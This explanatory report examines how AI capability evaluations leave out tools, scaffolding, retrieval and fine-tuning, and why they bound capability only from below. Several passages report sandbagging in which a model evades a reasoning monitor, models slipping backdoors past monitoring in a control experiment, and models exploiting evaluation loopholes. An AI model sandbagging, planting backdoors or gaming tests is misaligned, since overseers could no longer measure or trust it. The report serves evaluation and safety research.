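# What capability evaluations of AI models leave out: tools, scaffolding, retrieval and later fine-tuning

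## What an upper bound on capability claims, and what a test can show

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do when someone tries to get its best performance, which may differ from how the model tends to behave. For example, a chatbot may refuse to write malicious software but still be able to write a working version once someone has trained the refusals away. AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups run capability evaluations, often before a new model's release and often in fields where high ability would be dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems, helping a novice to make a biological weapon, or carrying out long projects without supervision.

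Evaluation results are used to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. This is a level of ability at which a developer's own rules, or a law, require stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or limits on who may use it. Developers set their thresholds in documents called frontier safety frameworks. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. A model below the threshold can be released with ordinary precautions, so much depends on whether the claim that it is below the threshold is correct.

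That sentence claims an upper bound, a level that the model's ability does not exceed. Tests more readily establish a lower bound by demonstrating that the model can reach a certain level. If a model breaks into a test server, it can break into that server, whatever later tests find. If it fails, it might still have succeeded with different prompts, different tools or more time. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it "a commonplace" of the field that tests bound capability only from below.

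Developers do not always claim an upper bound on a model's capabilities. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would.

### What people can change after the test

A finished model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the software that runs it. People can make it more capable without another large training run, and any change that does this is called a post-training enhancement. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

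A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a terminal, a web browser or a calculator. A scaffold, or harness, is the software that makes the model an agent by calling it in a loop, managing its memory and passing its commands to the tools. Retrieval means fetching documents or web pages and adding their text to the model's input, so that it can use facts its training didn't cover. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data or tasks. Inference compute is the computation the model uses on a task, and whoever runs the model controls it by limiting tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), steps and attempts. Because the number of attempts affects results so much, evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds.

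Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance, whether through tools, scaffolding, retrieval, fine-tuning or just better prompting. Evaluators often start from a helpful-only model, a version the developer has trained not to refuse, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

METR (2024), a research group that tests how well AI models work on their own, gives three reasons in its elicitation guidelines for actively eliciting a model's capabilities rather than testing it as it is. First, people may get hold of the weights and retrain them. That is certain with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters for anyone to run and modify, and possible with a closed one, through theft or through the developer's own staff. Second, even if the weights are safe, many people will use a widely available model with many different prompts and tools, and it is hard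 to set an upper limit on what they will come up with. Third, an outside evaluator may suspect that the developer has altered the model to fail the particular tasks in the test, and active elicitation makes that harder to do successfully.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) leaves open how much elicitation is enough. It aims for the score a model could likely reach with about as much enhancement as "a motivated bad actor would carry out", but acknowledges that there will always be some further way to improve the model at the task.

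### The elicitation gap

A little notation makes the problem exact. Write M for the model as released, and A for the set of all modifications that people could make to it. "No change at all" is a member of A. Combinations are members too: fine-tuning plus a browser is a modification in its own right, and someone who has tried each alone has not tried the pair. Write T for the part of A that the evaluators tested. For a modification a, let s(M + a) be the true performance of the modified model on a fixed set of tasks, meaning the average score it would get over endless runs with perfect grading. Every member of T is also a member of A, so

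max over T of s(M + a) ≤ max over A of s(M + a).

The elicitation gap is the right-hand side minus the left-hand side. It is never negative, and it is zero when the evaluators tried the best modification. They cannot tell from their own results whether they did, because the right-hand side depends on modifications that nobody ran.

The claim "below the threshold" means that s(M + a) is under the threshold for every addition a in A. A test can support this only for the additions in T. The rest of the subject concerns the additions that are in A but not in T.

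Evaluators also never see s itself, only a measured score that stands in for the left-hand side and can be too high. The model may have memorised the answers or guessed them by luck. METR treats six runs that score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point task as a warning sign, and notes that occasional success on very hard tasks may mean that a lucky guess is enough to pass. The grading code can also leak answers. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built software to find planted flaws in a program. An early version reported finding 100% of them because it was reading their labels in the source code comments. Models can cheat too, and Bengio and colleagues say that exploiting loopholes in evaluations has become more common. An evaluator who tries many set-ups and reports the best result will also tend to pick one whose score was raised by luck.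 So the usual remark that a test gives a lower bound holds for a clean test, but a contaminated one may give no bound at all.

Chance can also hide an ability that a model has. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be nearly 26%, since a model with that rate would fail all ten trials about one time in twenty. Concluding that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 failures in a row. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a one-sided statistical test to decide whether k successes in n trials are enough to conclude that the true rate is below a safety threshold. They also give a procedure that stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient, which reduces the number of trials by up to 40% on average when the ability is absent. Applied to published data, their method shows that several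 widely cited negative findings rested on too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

More trials reduce this sampling uncertainty but do not narrow the elicitation gap. For example, a thousand failures without a browser are very weak evidence of how the model would perform with one.

The tasks are also a sample. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski ask when results on some tasks can support a guarantee about the whole family those tasks come from. This problem remains even if a team has tried every modification in A.

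### An example with invented numbers

In an example with made-up numbers, a model's true score out of 100 is 30 as released, 38 with tools and 45 after fine-tuning. The threshold is 40.

The evaluators test the model as released and with tools. Their best result is 38, and they report that the model is below the threshold. Their numbers are correct, but A also contains fine-tuning, and the best result over A is 45. The elicitation gap is therefore 45 − 38 = 7 points, and their conclusion is false. The gap may be larger still if somebody can fine-tune the model and then give it tools, because no one has measured that combination.

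Now suppose a few answers leak and raise the model's measured score with tools from 38 to 42. The evaluators announce that the model has crossed the threshold. They are right, because of the fine-tuning, but their evidence is worthless because the leak inflated the score.

### Three ways to deal with a modification

An evaluator who knows about fine-tuning in this example can do one of three things about it.

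One option is to test it. The evaluators fine-tune the model, find 45 and withdraw the claim. This is the most direct option and often the most expensive, since the list of possible modifications is endless. METR proposes a cheaper approximation, in which evaluators do some basic elicitation, look at how the model still fails, and correct the failures that a small fix would obviously remove, such as a refusal or a prompt cut short by a bug. They may even count such runs as successes. This lets them estimate what a moderately better set-up would reach without building it. METR describes these recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", which it had not yet checked by experiment.

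Another is to argue that nobody can make the modification. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells no fine-tuning service, outsiders cannot fine-tune the model. For outsiders, A then no longer includes fine-tuning, the best remaining score is 38, and the original claim is true as long as the servers stay secure. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point to expert opinion that determined state actors could already steal the weights of leading models. The argument does not work for open-weight models. It is not much use against prompting either, because anyone who can type to the model can try a better prompt.

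The remaining option is to leave the modification untested and add a safety margin to the measured score before comparing it with the threshold. Here a margin of 2 points is enough to prevent the wrong conclusion, since 38 + 2 reaches 40, but it takes 7 points to cover what the model can really do. METR (2024), in a study that accompanies its guidelines, wants the margin to cover improvements by the developer before the next round of testing and improvements by reckless or malicious outsiders, particularly after a theft of the weights. Lowering the threshold has the same effect as adding a margin. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model is unable to carry out serious cyberattacks, uses conservative thresholds to allow for elicitation that may have fallen short. How far a margin can be trusted depends on the evidence for its size,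 and METR asks evaluators to declare that they believe theirs is sufficient and, ideally, to let another team try to prove them wrong.

Whether a modification needs testing can depend on who could make it. A developer might argue that it doesn't need to test fine-tuning by customers, but still have to test fine-tuning by its own staff, who have access to the weights.

A modification that gets none of these treatments is unmodelled. The conclusion then assumes, without a stated reason, that the modification makes no difference.

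### Whether a bound is possible at all

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, and that more thorough work within the present approach will not change this. They argue mainly that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the best a model can do. Further training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model may let it succeed where it had failed. In one test they cite, of finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of flaw. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. They also worry that, because a model can pick up skills from the material in front of it, one that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might acquire the missing skills while it works.

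Barnett and Thiergart concede that a negative result could, in principle, be informative about human misuse. For that risk, evaluators need to find only what people could get the model to do, which may be less than everything it could do. If evaluators are reliably better at this than attackers, their failure to find a dangerous capability is evidence that attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations do not meet this condition. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a state, and once the weights are public, attackers are in essentially the same position as evaluators. The concession also does not extend to an AI system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had found.

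The opposite position appears in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from an AI safety research organisation. It defines a capability evaluation as something that produces a number, and the number has to be an upper bound: in a given deployment, the models in question will not score higher than this on a chosen measure of risk. The work typically goes in four steps, and the post illustrates them with an experiment on models that write code:

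1. Specify a risk metric. In the experiment this is proportional to the number of backdoors, or hidden ways into a system, that a model would insert into the developer's code over a deployment.
2. Construct a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it. The researchers set programming problems in which the model tries to slip backdoors past monitoring.
3. Elicit capabilities. A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, prompts the models to carry out promising attacks.
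4. Extrapolate from the proxy task to the risk metric. The researchers use statistics and game theory to make a conservative estimate of the backdoors in a real deployment.

The bound comes from a substitution. In place of the people who might misuse the model, the developer puts testers at least as dangerous as they are, whom the post calls "bounding adversaries". If the stand-ins cannot reach a dangerous score, the real attackers should not either. For human attackers, then, the question of whether elicitation was good enough becomes a comparison of labour and skill. The post imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors. That is more people than the likely combined pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and each of them is probably more skilled. (The post makes a second substitution for models that might perform better in deployment than in the test, including models that hide their ability,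 and spends most of its length there.)

The argument assumes a fixed deployment, in which the model and its surroundings do not change, because the red team standing in for attackers must match everyone whose work an attacker could use. This is manageable on the day of the test, when the red team can read the same published research as a terrorist. Over the following two years, thousands of researchers will publish better scaffolds and training methods that the terrorist can also use, and a developer probably cannot find a stand-in for, in the post's words, "the entirety of the ML research community". Redwood Research therefore divides time into periods, treats the deployment as fixed within each, and has the developer repeat the evaluation as methods improve, so that the red team keeps up with published research. This approach requires the software to stay secure on the developer's servers,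 so that the developer can restrict a model it finds has become dangerous. Repeating the test on an open-weight model can reveal the danger, but the developer cannot recall copies already released.

Barnett and Thiergart use a different set A from Redwood Research. Theirs includes future techniques and whatever an autonomous system might do with itself, so no finite list of tests can give a maximum over it. For human attackers, Redwood Research restricts A to what particular people could do to a particular model during a particular period. Barnett and Thiergart make nearly the same argument in their concession on misuse. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether real evaluations meet the condition, and here the sceptics have the stronger case. Defining an evaluation as something that yields an upper bound does not make any given evaluation yield one, and the post itself calls the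 effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". The comparison of skills is also less conclusive than it looks. A strong red team will probably find what weaker attackers would find, but a large crowd of weaker attackers needs only one member to stumble on a trick that the team missed.

Checking the comparison also requires knowing which attackers the red team was supposed to match. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one framework in which the company promises to extrapolate from the resources it spent on elicitation to those available to the relevant attackers. The framework lists fine-tuning, multi-agent set-ups and tools among its elicitation methods. The reviewers gave it 75% on this point. They still wanted to know, among other things, what resources the company assumed the attackers had and how much computation went into the fine-tuning.

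Any upper bound depends on assumptions about who might modify the model, how and when, and a score reported without its conditions is hard to use. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a capability claim that does not specify the elicitation behind it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Riegler and colleagues want developers to publish their results as lower bounds and disclose the elicitation conditions, so that others know what the tests did and did not cover. Some researchers already do this. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models with larger token budgets and repeated submissions but only one scaffold, and its limitations section describes the results as a conservative lower bound on what such methods can achieve, and explicitly not an upper bound.

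### Where the word "under-approximation" comes from

An evaluation that examines only some of the possible modifications is an under-approximation, because its result can fall below the true maximum. The term comes from program analysis, the study of tools that work out what a piece of software could do without running it. Such a tool is sound if its result covers every possible execution, which it achieves by over-approximating, or including behaviour that never actually occurs. Livshits and colleagues (2015), in *In Defense of Soundiness*, observed that practical tools for whole programs are not fully sound. The tools cover most of a language soundly but under-approximate a few awkward features, such as JavaScript's eval, which runs a string of text as code. An analysis may simply assume that eval does nothing. Livshits and colleagues accepted such shortcuts, since sound treatment often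 makes a tool useless, but objected that papers mentioned them only in passing, which led casual readers to conclude that the analysis was sound. They asked authors to state what they leave out and to assess how much it matters. A later work, *Systematic Evaluation of the Unsoundness of Call Graph Construction Algorithms for Java* (2018), designed a test suite that gives each algorithm a "fingerprint" of its soundiness. Livshits and colleagues do not discuss AI, and the comparison with AI evaluations is this report's own. The nearest parallel in the AI literature is probably *LLM Capability Limits* (2026), which describes elicitation as enlarging an inner region of observed ability and proposes reporting an evaluation's coverage as the gap between that region and an outer one. Livshits and colleagues also complained that telling readers an analysis is sound except for two features does not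 help them if nearly every real program uses both. Telling readers that a model is safe except for fine-tuning helps about as little when anyone can download the weights.

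## What evaluation reports say they assumed, and what standards ask them to say

Developers publish most of their capability evaluations in system cards, long documents released with new models. A card gives a separate verdict on each of several kinds of danger. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026), OpenAI concludes that its flagship model, Astra, has reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. It treats Astra as having reached the level below, "High", in biology and chemistry, and puts it below High in AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to do AI research.

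The cybersecurity verdict is the easiest to support because it requires only a lower bound on Astra's capability. That bound comes from OpenAI's laboratory, where Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turned them into a working attack. The other two verdicts require upper bounds because they place Astra below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement.

OpenAI puts one caveat before all three. It tried several elicitation methods, but "evaluations represent a lower bound on potential capabilities", because more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out more. The caveat is harmless for cybersecurity, but OpenAI's verdict on biology is right only if these changes would make no difference to it. OpenAI had already used nearly the same words in its GPT-4.5 card in February 2025. A standing caveat warns readers, which is part of what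 Livshits and colleagues wanted from program analysts, but readers still have to go through the tests one at a time to learn which changes OpenAI tried on each.

### Four conclusions, change by change

The table does this for Astra's three verdicts, and its last column covers an academic evaluation, *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *FUSE* scored twelve commercial models on chemical and biological danger and claims to bound the help a non-expert could get from them.

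| | OpenAI: Astra, biology | Astra, cybersecurity | Astra, AI self-improvement | Jin and colleagues: twelve models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | High, not Critical | Critical | Not High | A bound on help to non-experts |
| Tools | Tested: Python and sequence-analysis software | Tested: debuggers and disassemblers | Tested: coding environments and GPUs | Not used |
| Scaffolding | Only the general statement that OpenAI varied it "where relevant" | Tested: OpenAI's Codex harness, up to 64 subagents | In one test, a harness for the reference solutions but not for the scored ones | Long-running agents excluded by the threat model |
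| Retrieval | Web search in one of the four current Critical-level tests | Web access in some tests, none in others | Internet access in one test | Not used |
| Fine-tuning | Helpful-only version tested; no training for the task reported | No run reported | No run reported | Ruled out: the attacker has only API access |
| Compute limits | Not mentioned | Token cap in one test; up to five attempts in another; longest runs over a day | In one test, one GPU for five hours; in another, three submissions | Five rounds of dialogue per scenario |
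| Decisive words | "none are above the Critical threshold" | "Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity threshold" | "Astra does not reach our High threshold" | "All CB runs use Content-Only mode" |

Nobody in the table covers an untested modification with a margin. The fullest testing also belongs to the cybersecurity verdict, which needed it least.

### Scores that a better set-up might raise

OpenAI bases its self-improvement verdict on five tests, three of which had modest set-ups. In one, Astra gets a small open model, a single GPU and five hours to improve the model by further training, while the full version of the test allows ten hours. In another, Astra has to speed up the training of a small language model, again on one GPU, and OpenAI says that success there does not demonstrate an ability to run training at the largest scale.

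The last of the three consists of 72 machine-learning competition problems. OpenAI used a harness that spends extra compute to produce strong reference solutions. It then had models solve the problems without the harness and ranked their solutions against the reference solutions. OpenAI does not say which model produced the reference solutions. If it was Astra, OpenAI had a stronger set-up available but scored Astra without it.

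The verdict may still be right. In the most realistic of the five tests, Astra had to explain 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. It solved 78%, which OpenAI says is below its indicative threshold for High. The verdict would be wrong if a longer run or a better harness raised enough scores above the threshold, and OpenAI doesn't describe trying either in its account of the debugging test.

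The cybersecurity results suggest how much a model's tools and test setup can matter. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI in closed environments without public internet access. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access, the Codex harness and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of the task. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit for a browser build that lacked some of the usual protections. Twelve hours later, it had adapted the exploit to the official release. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

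Both the targets and the set-ups differed, so nobody can say how much of the difference in results came from tools and time. But a reader who had seen only Irregular's result could easily have concluded that Astra could not succeed against hardened targets.

Even OpenAI's more generous test left out a knowledgeable human partner, which is a very ordinary modification. OpenAI barred its experts from giving Astra ideas or directing its research, though it noted that a researcher steers most agent-assisted work of this kind. The omission did not undermine the result because Astra succeeded anyway, but a failure would have been weak evidence about what a skilled attacker could do with Astra.

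Treating a low score as a limit on a model's capability also assumes that the model was trying. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately missed. OpenAI concludes that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it held back on the tests behind the verdicts. But it does mean that finding no signs of sandbagging offers little reassurance that a model was trying.

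### Refusals and the helpful-only model

OpenAI counts every refusal in its High-level biology tests as a correct answer, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. It calls the result "a conservative upper bound on performance".

On one test, correcting for refusals moves Astra's score from below OpenAI's indicative threshold to above it. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and the threshold is the experts' consensus score of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, or 90% with refusals counted as successes. If Astra answered each question once, it got 38 right, refused 16 and got 6 wrong. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of the calculation, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%.

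OpenAI's phrase "upper bound" is correct only with respect to refusals. Under the conditions of the test, the model could not have scored higher merely by refusing less, but it might have scored higher with a browser. On a test of faulty laboratory protocols, Astra's corrected score is 45.37%, below the threshold of 54%. OpenAI does not specify whether Astra could search the web in that test, although a general note on cost estimates mentions tool calls. The same section of the card also contains a general lower bound.

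For the Critical level, OpenAI uses a helpful-only model. The assumption is that this version shows what the released model could do for somebody who got past its refusals. The results do not follow one pattern:

- On predicting how mutations change a human protein, the helpful-only model scored 0.35 and the ordinary Astra 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60.
- On predicting which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, the helpful-only model did slightly better, 0.45 against 0.42, with the threshold at 0.75.
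- On predicting mutations in a virus that infects bacteria, where lower is better, it scored 12.58 against 13.13, and the threshold was 9.40.

OpenAI sensibly reports the better figure for the protein test. The helpful-only version's lower score could be due to chance, or the training that removed its refusals could have reduced its ability somewhat. Testing only that version could therefore understate what the released model can do. This probably doesn't matter for Astra, because its scores are so far from the thresholds.

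The assumption fails more seriously if an attacker does more than remove refusals. A helpful-only model has learned to comply but may not have learned anything new about biology. Someone with access to the weights could also train it on protein or virus data, and a helpful-only score is not an upper bound on what the resulting model could do.

### Fine-tuning and the security of the weights

OpenAI reports no such training for Astra. It says fine-tuning could raise the scores, and in a separate part of the card it describes access controls and monitoring against theft of the weights. A reader can combine the two into the familiar argument from secure weights, but OpenAI does not make that argument in its capability assessment, so it does not state the conditions the argument depends on.

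The argument would fail if the model were stolen, or if OpenAI later published its weights or sold a fine-tuning service for it. The argument also does not cover OpenAI's own staff. That may be irrelevant to a threshold about novices with a chatbot, but it matters a great deal for self-improvement, because OpenAI's researchers are the people most likely to adapt the model to research work.

The argument could not be made for the open-weight gpt-oss models, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) fine-tuned them as an attacker might.

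### Treating a threshold as reached

In August 2026, before it had finished testing Astra, OpenAI stopped trying to set an upper bound on the model's cybersecurity capability. It announced that the early results were so strong that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". It strengthened its safeguards, and in the September card it confirmed that Astra met the threshold.

OpenAI's High rating for Astra in biology is also a precaution. After its scores are corrected for refusals, Astra exceeds the indicative thresholds on three of four tests. OpenAI suspects that two of those tests have become too easy to be informative, and acknowledges that laboratory studies with people might change the conclusion. In the meantime, it applies the safeguards for a High rating.

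This is a sound way to handle uncertainty about elicitation. The safeguards for that level are in place even if the developer has underestimated the model, and if it has overestimated the model, the result is some unnecessary restriction. But the developer still needs an upper bound at the next level. Treating Astra as High in biology is enough only if Astra is not Critical, and OpenAI has to establish that from tests with the helpful-only model, without having tried fine-tuning.

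### Judging a model by an earlier one

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, argues instead by comparison with a slightly older model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's framework distinguishes CB-1, the ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons, from CB-2, which concerns new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The executive summary supports this by reporting that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying.

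Anthropic expressed some uncertainty about the earlier judgment, made in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and its sister model, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had used a similar comparison, arguing that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than a model Anthropic had already assessed.

In the notation of the previous section, let M be the older model and N the new one. Suppose M really is below the threshold under every modification in A. Then N is below it too if

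s(N + a) ≤ s(M + a) for every a in A.

Testing can confirm the inequality only for the modifications in T. The inequality could fail for other modifications if the new model gains more from a tool or scaffold than the old one did. This is plausible here because Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as better at agentic work and computer use than its predecessor, Opus 5. If the older model's assessment missed something, the error also carries over to every model judged by comparison with it.

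The method has some merit. If the testers did equally badly at eliciting both models' capabilities, a comparison may be right even though both scores are too low. Anthropic also points to specific failures that limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. Giving a model a browser would probably help less with persistent poor judgment than with gaps in factual knowledge, but this would need to be tested.

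OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests on GPT-5 "pro", which was the same model running with parallel computation. In its 2025 GPT-5 system card, it called the ordinary version's results "strong proxies". That holds only if parallel computation adds little to the model's performance on the dangerous tasks, which is an empirical question.

For AI research, Anthropic also reports that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. These measures track real work done with the tools its staff actually used, so they avoid the artificial limits of a benchmark. They cannot cover ways of using the model that the staff had not yet worked out.

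Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with its conclusion, which is true but weaker than it may sound. METR (2026) had access over ten business days through an API, the interface software uses to call a model. It ran five tasks, calls its evaluation preliminary, and warns that the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

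In its Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic mentions a "temporarily wider safety margin". This refers to how readily its filters block suspicious cybersecurity requests, not to an allowance added to a capability score.

### What FUSE bounds, and for whom

Jin and colleagues, of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, go further than the companies by explicitly claiming a bound. They ask how far a model could help an attacker get through three stages: learning hazardous facts, getting past the model's refusals, and obtaining usable instructions.

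The evaluation tests the stages separately. Each model first answers 3,773 multiple-choice questions. An automated red-team agent then takes the model through 298 scenarios, each with five rounds of increasing pressure that adapt to the model's last reply. Finally, the model answers 200 open-ended questions, and another language model grades how usable the answers would be.

They assume an attacker who understands science in general, has no expertise in the field and no laboratory, and can query a commercial API repeatedly. The evaluation's prompts come from expert-written benchmarks and an automated escalation procedure. For this reason, they write, the evaluation "conservatively bounds the uplift available when a non-expert adversary is assisted" by such templates, where uplift means the extra help a person gets from the model. Redwood Research reasoned similarly when it used stronger testers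 in place of real attackers.

That makes the test conservative about skill at prompting. It is not conservative about much else.

All the chemical and biological runs used text alone, with no tools. The framework also has a mode that gives the model a command line, Python and web search, but Jin and colleagues used it only for a cybersecurity pilot on three older models, which they describe as a limited feasibility check. Their threat model excludes long-running autonomous agents and attacks that compromise a model's tools. It includes a novice whose chatbot searches the web, as chatbots now commonly do, but nobody tested that case.

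The simulated attacker is also less persistent than the assumed one, who can query the model repeatedly. The simulated attacker stops after five rounds, but a real one can return the next day with a different story.

TheVWay an evaluation scores empty replies can greatly change its result. Three of the Claude models returned an empty reply in 68% to 79% of turns, apparently because a filter on the provider's side removed the answer. Jin and colleagues give an empty reply nearly full marks for defence, so Claude Opus 4.5 scores 99.6 out of 100. If scenarios with only empty replies count as complete failures, it scores 28.8. Jin and colleagues publish both scores and warn that the filters make the results hard to interpret. The lower score is surely too pessimistic, because the model defended itself very well in scenarios where it replied throughout. But the gap between the scores is so wide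 that the test can establish little about the model itself, apart from the filter.

In the knowledge test, an empty reply counts as a wrong answer. OpenAI does the opposite in its biology tests, which is safer when the aim is to find an upper bound on capability.

The assumption of API access also fits some models better than others. DeepSeek publishes the weights of V3, one of the twelve models, so a result about the commercial service is irrelevant to an attacker who runs a private copy.

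Three human experts also scored a sample of the same material, and the grading model rated the models' defences 23.8 points higher than they did on a 100-point scale. The gap was largest for conversations that the experts considered unsafe. On the usability of dangerous instructions, the grader's scores were too cautious, rating them 18.4 points more dangerous than the experts did. Jin and colleagues sensibly use the grader "to rank models, not to measure absolute risk". But an upper bound is a claim about absolute risk, so scores that cannot measure absolute risk cannot provide one.

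Nor did anyone measure uplift directly. That would take a group of novices working with the model and another working without it.

The claim is most defensible for a person without expertise who types text into the provider's own service, uses no search or other tools, stops after five rounds and faces the filters that were running at the time. Even for that person, the results are better for ranking the services than for setting an upper limit on the help they give. They set no upper limit for an expert, someone using agent software or someone with a private copy of the weights.

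### What the EU Code, STREAM and NIST ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring evaluators to address these omissions. The Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

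The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models, those with what the Act calls systemic risk. Signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the danger of underestimating a model. The Code's examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and changing the scaffolding, tools and compute available during the test. At a minimum, evaluators must match both the elicitation abilities of the misusers relevant to the risk and the context in which people will use the model, including equivalent scaffolding and tools.

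The requirement about misusers is close to Redwood Research's "bounding adversaries" and has the same difficulty, because somebody must decide who the misusers are and what they can do. Fine-tuning appears as an example, so a signatory might reasonably skip it where the relevant attackers cannot fine-tune the model. The requirement about context is easier to check. A text-only test would not meet it for a model that people mostly use with web search. Signatories send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and may publish only summaries, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a signatory met either requirement.

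McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a voluntary disclosure standard for reports on chemical and biological evaluations. Developers who follow it report, among other things, which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active and how they elicited the model's abilities. A developer could satisfy a disclosure standard by stating that it did no fine-tuning, which would tell readers about the gap without reducing it.

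The American guidance is advisory. In January 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which covers the whole process of managing misuse, from anticipating threats and protecting the weights to measuring and reporting risk. NIST's January 2026 draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. Neither draft obliges a developer to try any particular modification.

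### What outside evaluators can reach

An evaluator can test only the modifications that the developer's access arrangements permit. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) set out a taxonomy of these arrangements in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate access to the model, information about it and the time allowed, because an evaluator can be well supplied with one and short of another. They then define three levels:

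- AL1 combines black-box access, in which the evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs, with minimal information.
- AL2 combines grey-box access, which goes partway into the system, with substantial information.
- AL3 combines white-box access, which includes the model's internals, with comprehensive information.

They argue that more access reduces false negatives, cases in which an evaluator misses a dangerous ability that the model has. More access also creates security risks and takes up the developer's staff time, but they think technical safeguards and practices from other industries can largely contain both.

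The Astra card shows how much testing arrangements can vary for a single model. SecureBio received a pre-release version and a helpful-only version, and ran its capability tests with OpenAI's production filters switched off, so it could examine abilities that an ordinary customer would never see. Four private companies that tried to defeat the safeguards had grey-box access, with feedback on which layer had blocked an attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute studied how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning, but it had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. It said this made it less certain whether Astra could evade monitors in practice, and it made no claim about that.

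A short schedule can limit an evaluation as much as limited access does. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, which was enough time for five tasks. An evaluator on such a schedule has little time to build a new scaffold, see where it fails and improve it.

An outside evaluator with API access but no fine-tuning service cannot find out what fine-tuning would add, however thorough the permitted tests are. Refusals are less of an obstacle because they are visible in the output, so an evaluator without a helpful-only model can at least count them as successes, as OpenAI does. Evaluators can't make a similar correction for fine-tuning, because the released model's answers don't directly show what a retrained copy would have written.

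## Tools and retrieval: what the model can reach while it works

Anyone who can send text to a model can paste in a document or connect the model to a terminal. Tools and retrieval are therefore harder to rule out by argument than fine-tuning, so an evaluator has to test them or leave a safety margin for them.

### How a tool call works

A language model produces text and can't run a program itself, so the software around it runs programs for it:

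1. The software describes the available tools in the model's input, giving each tool's name and the information it needs.
2. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for example the name of a debugger and the file to run in it.
3. The software recognises the request, pauses the model and runs the program.
4. The software adds the program's output to the model's input as ordinary text.
5. The model continues from this longer input, either with another request or with its final answer.

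Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, write such a run down as a history:

H = {q, (τ₀, a₀, o₀), (τ₁, a₁, o₁), …, (τₙ, aₙ)}

Here q is the question, τ is a piece of reasoning, a is an action such as a tool call, and o is the observation that comes back. The last action is the answer. At each step the model produces its next reasoning and action from the history so far, while its weights stay the same. Without tools, the history contains no observations, so the model has to get everything right from the question alone.

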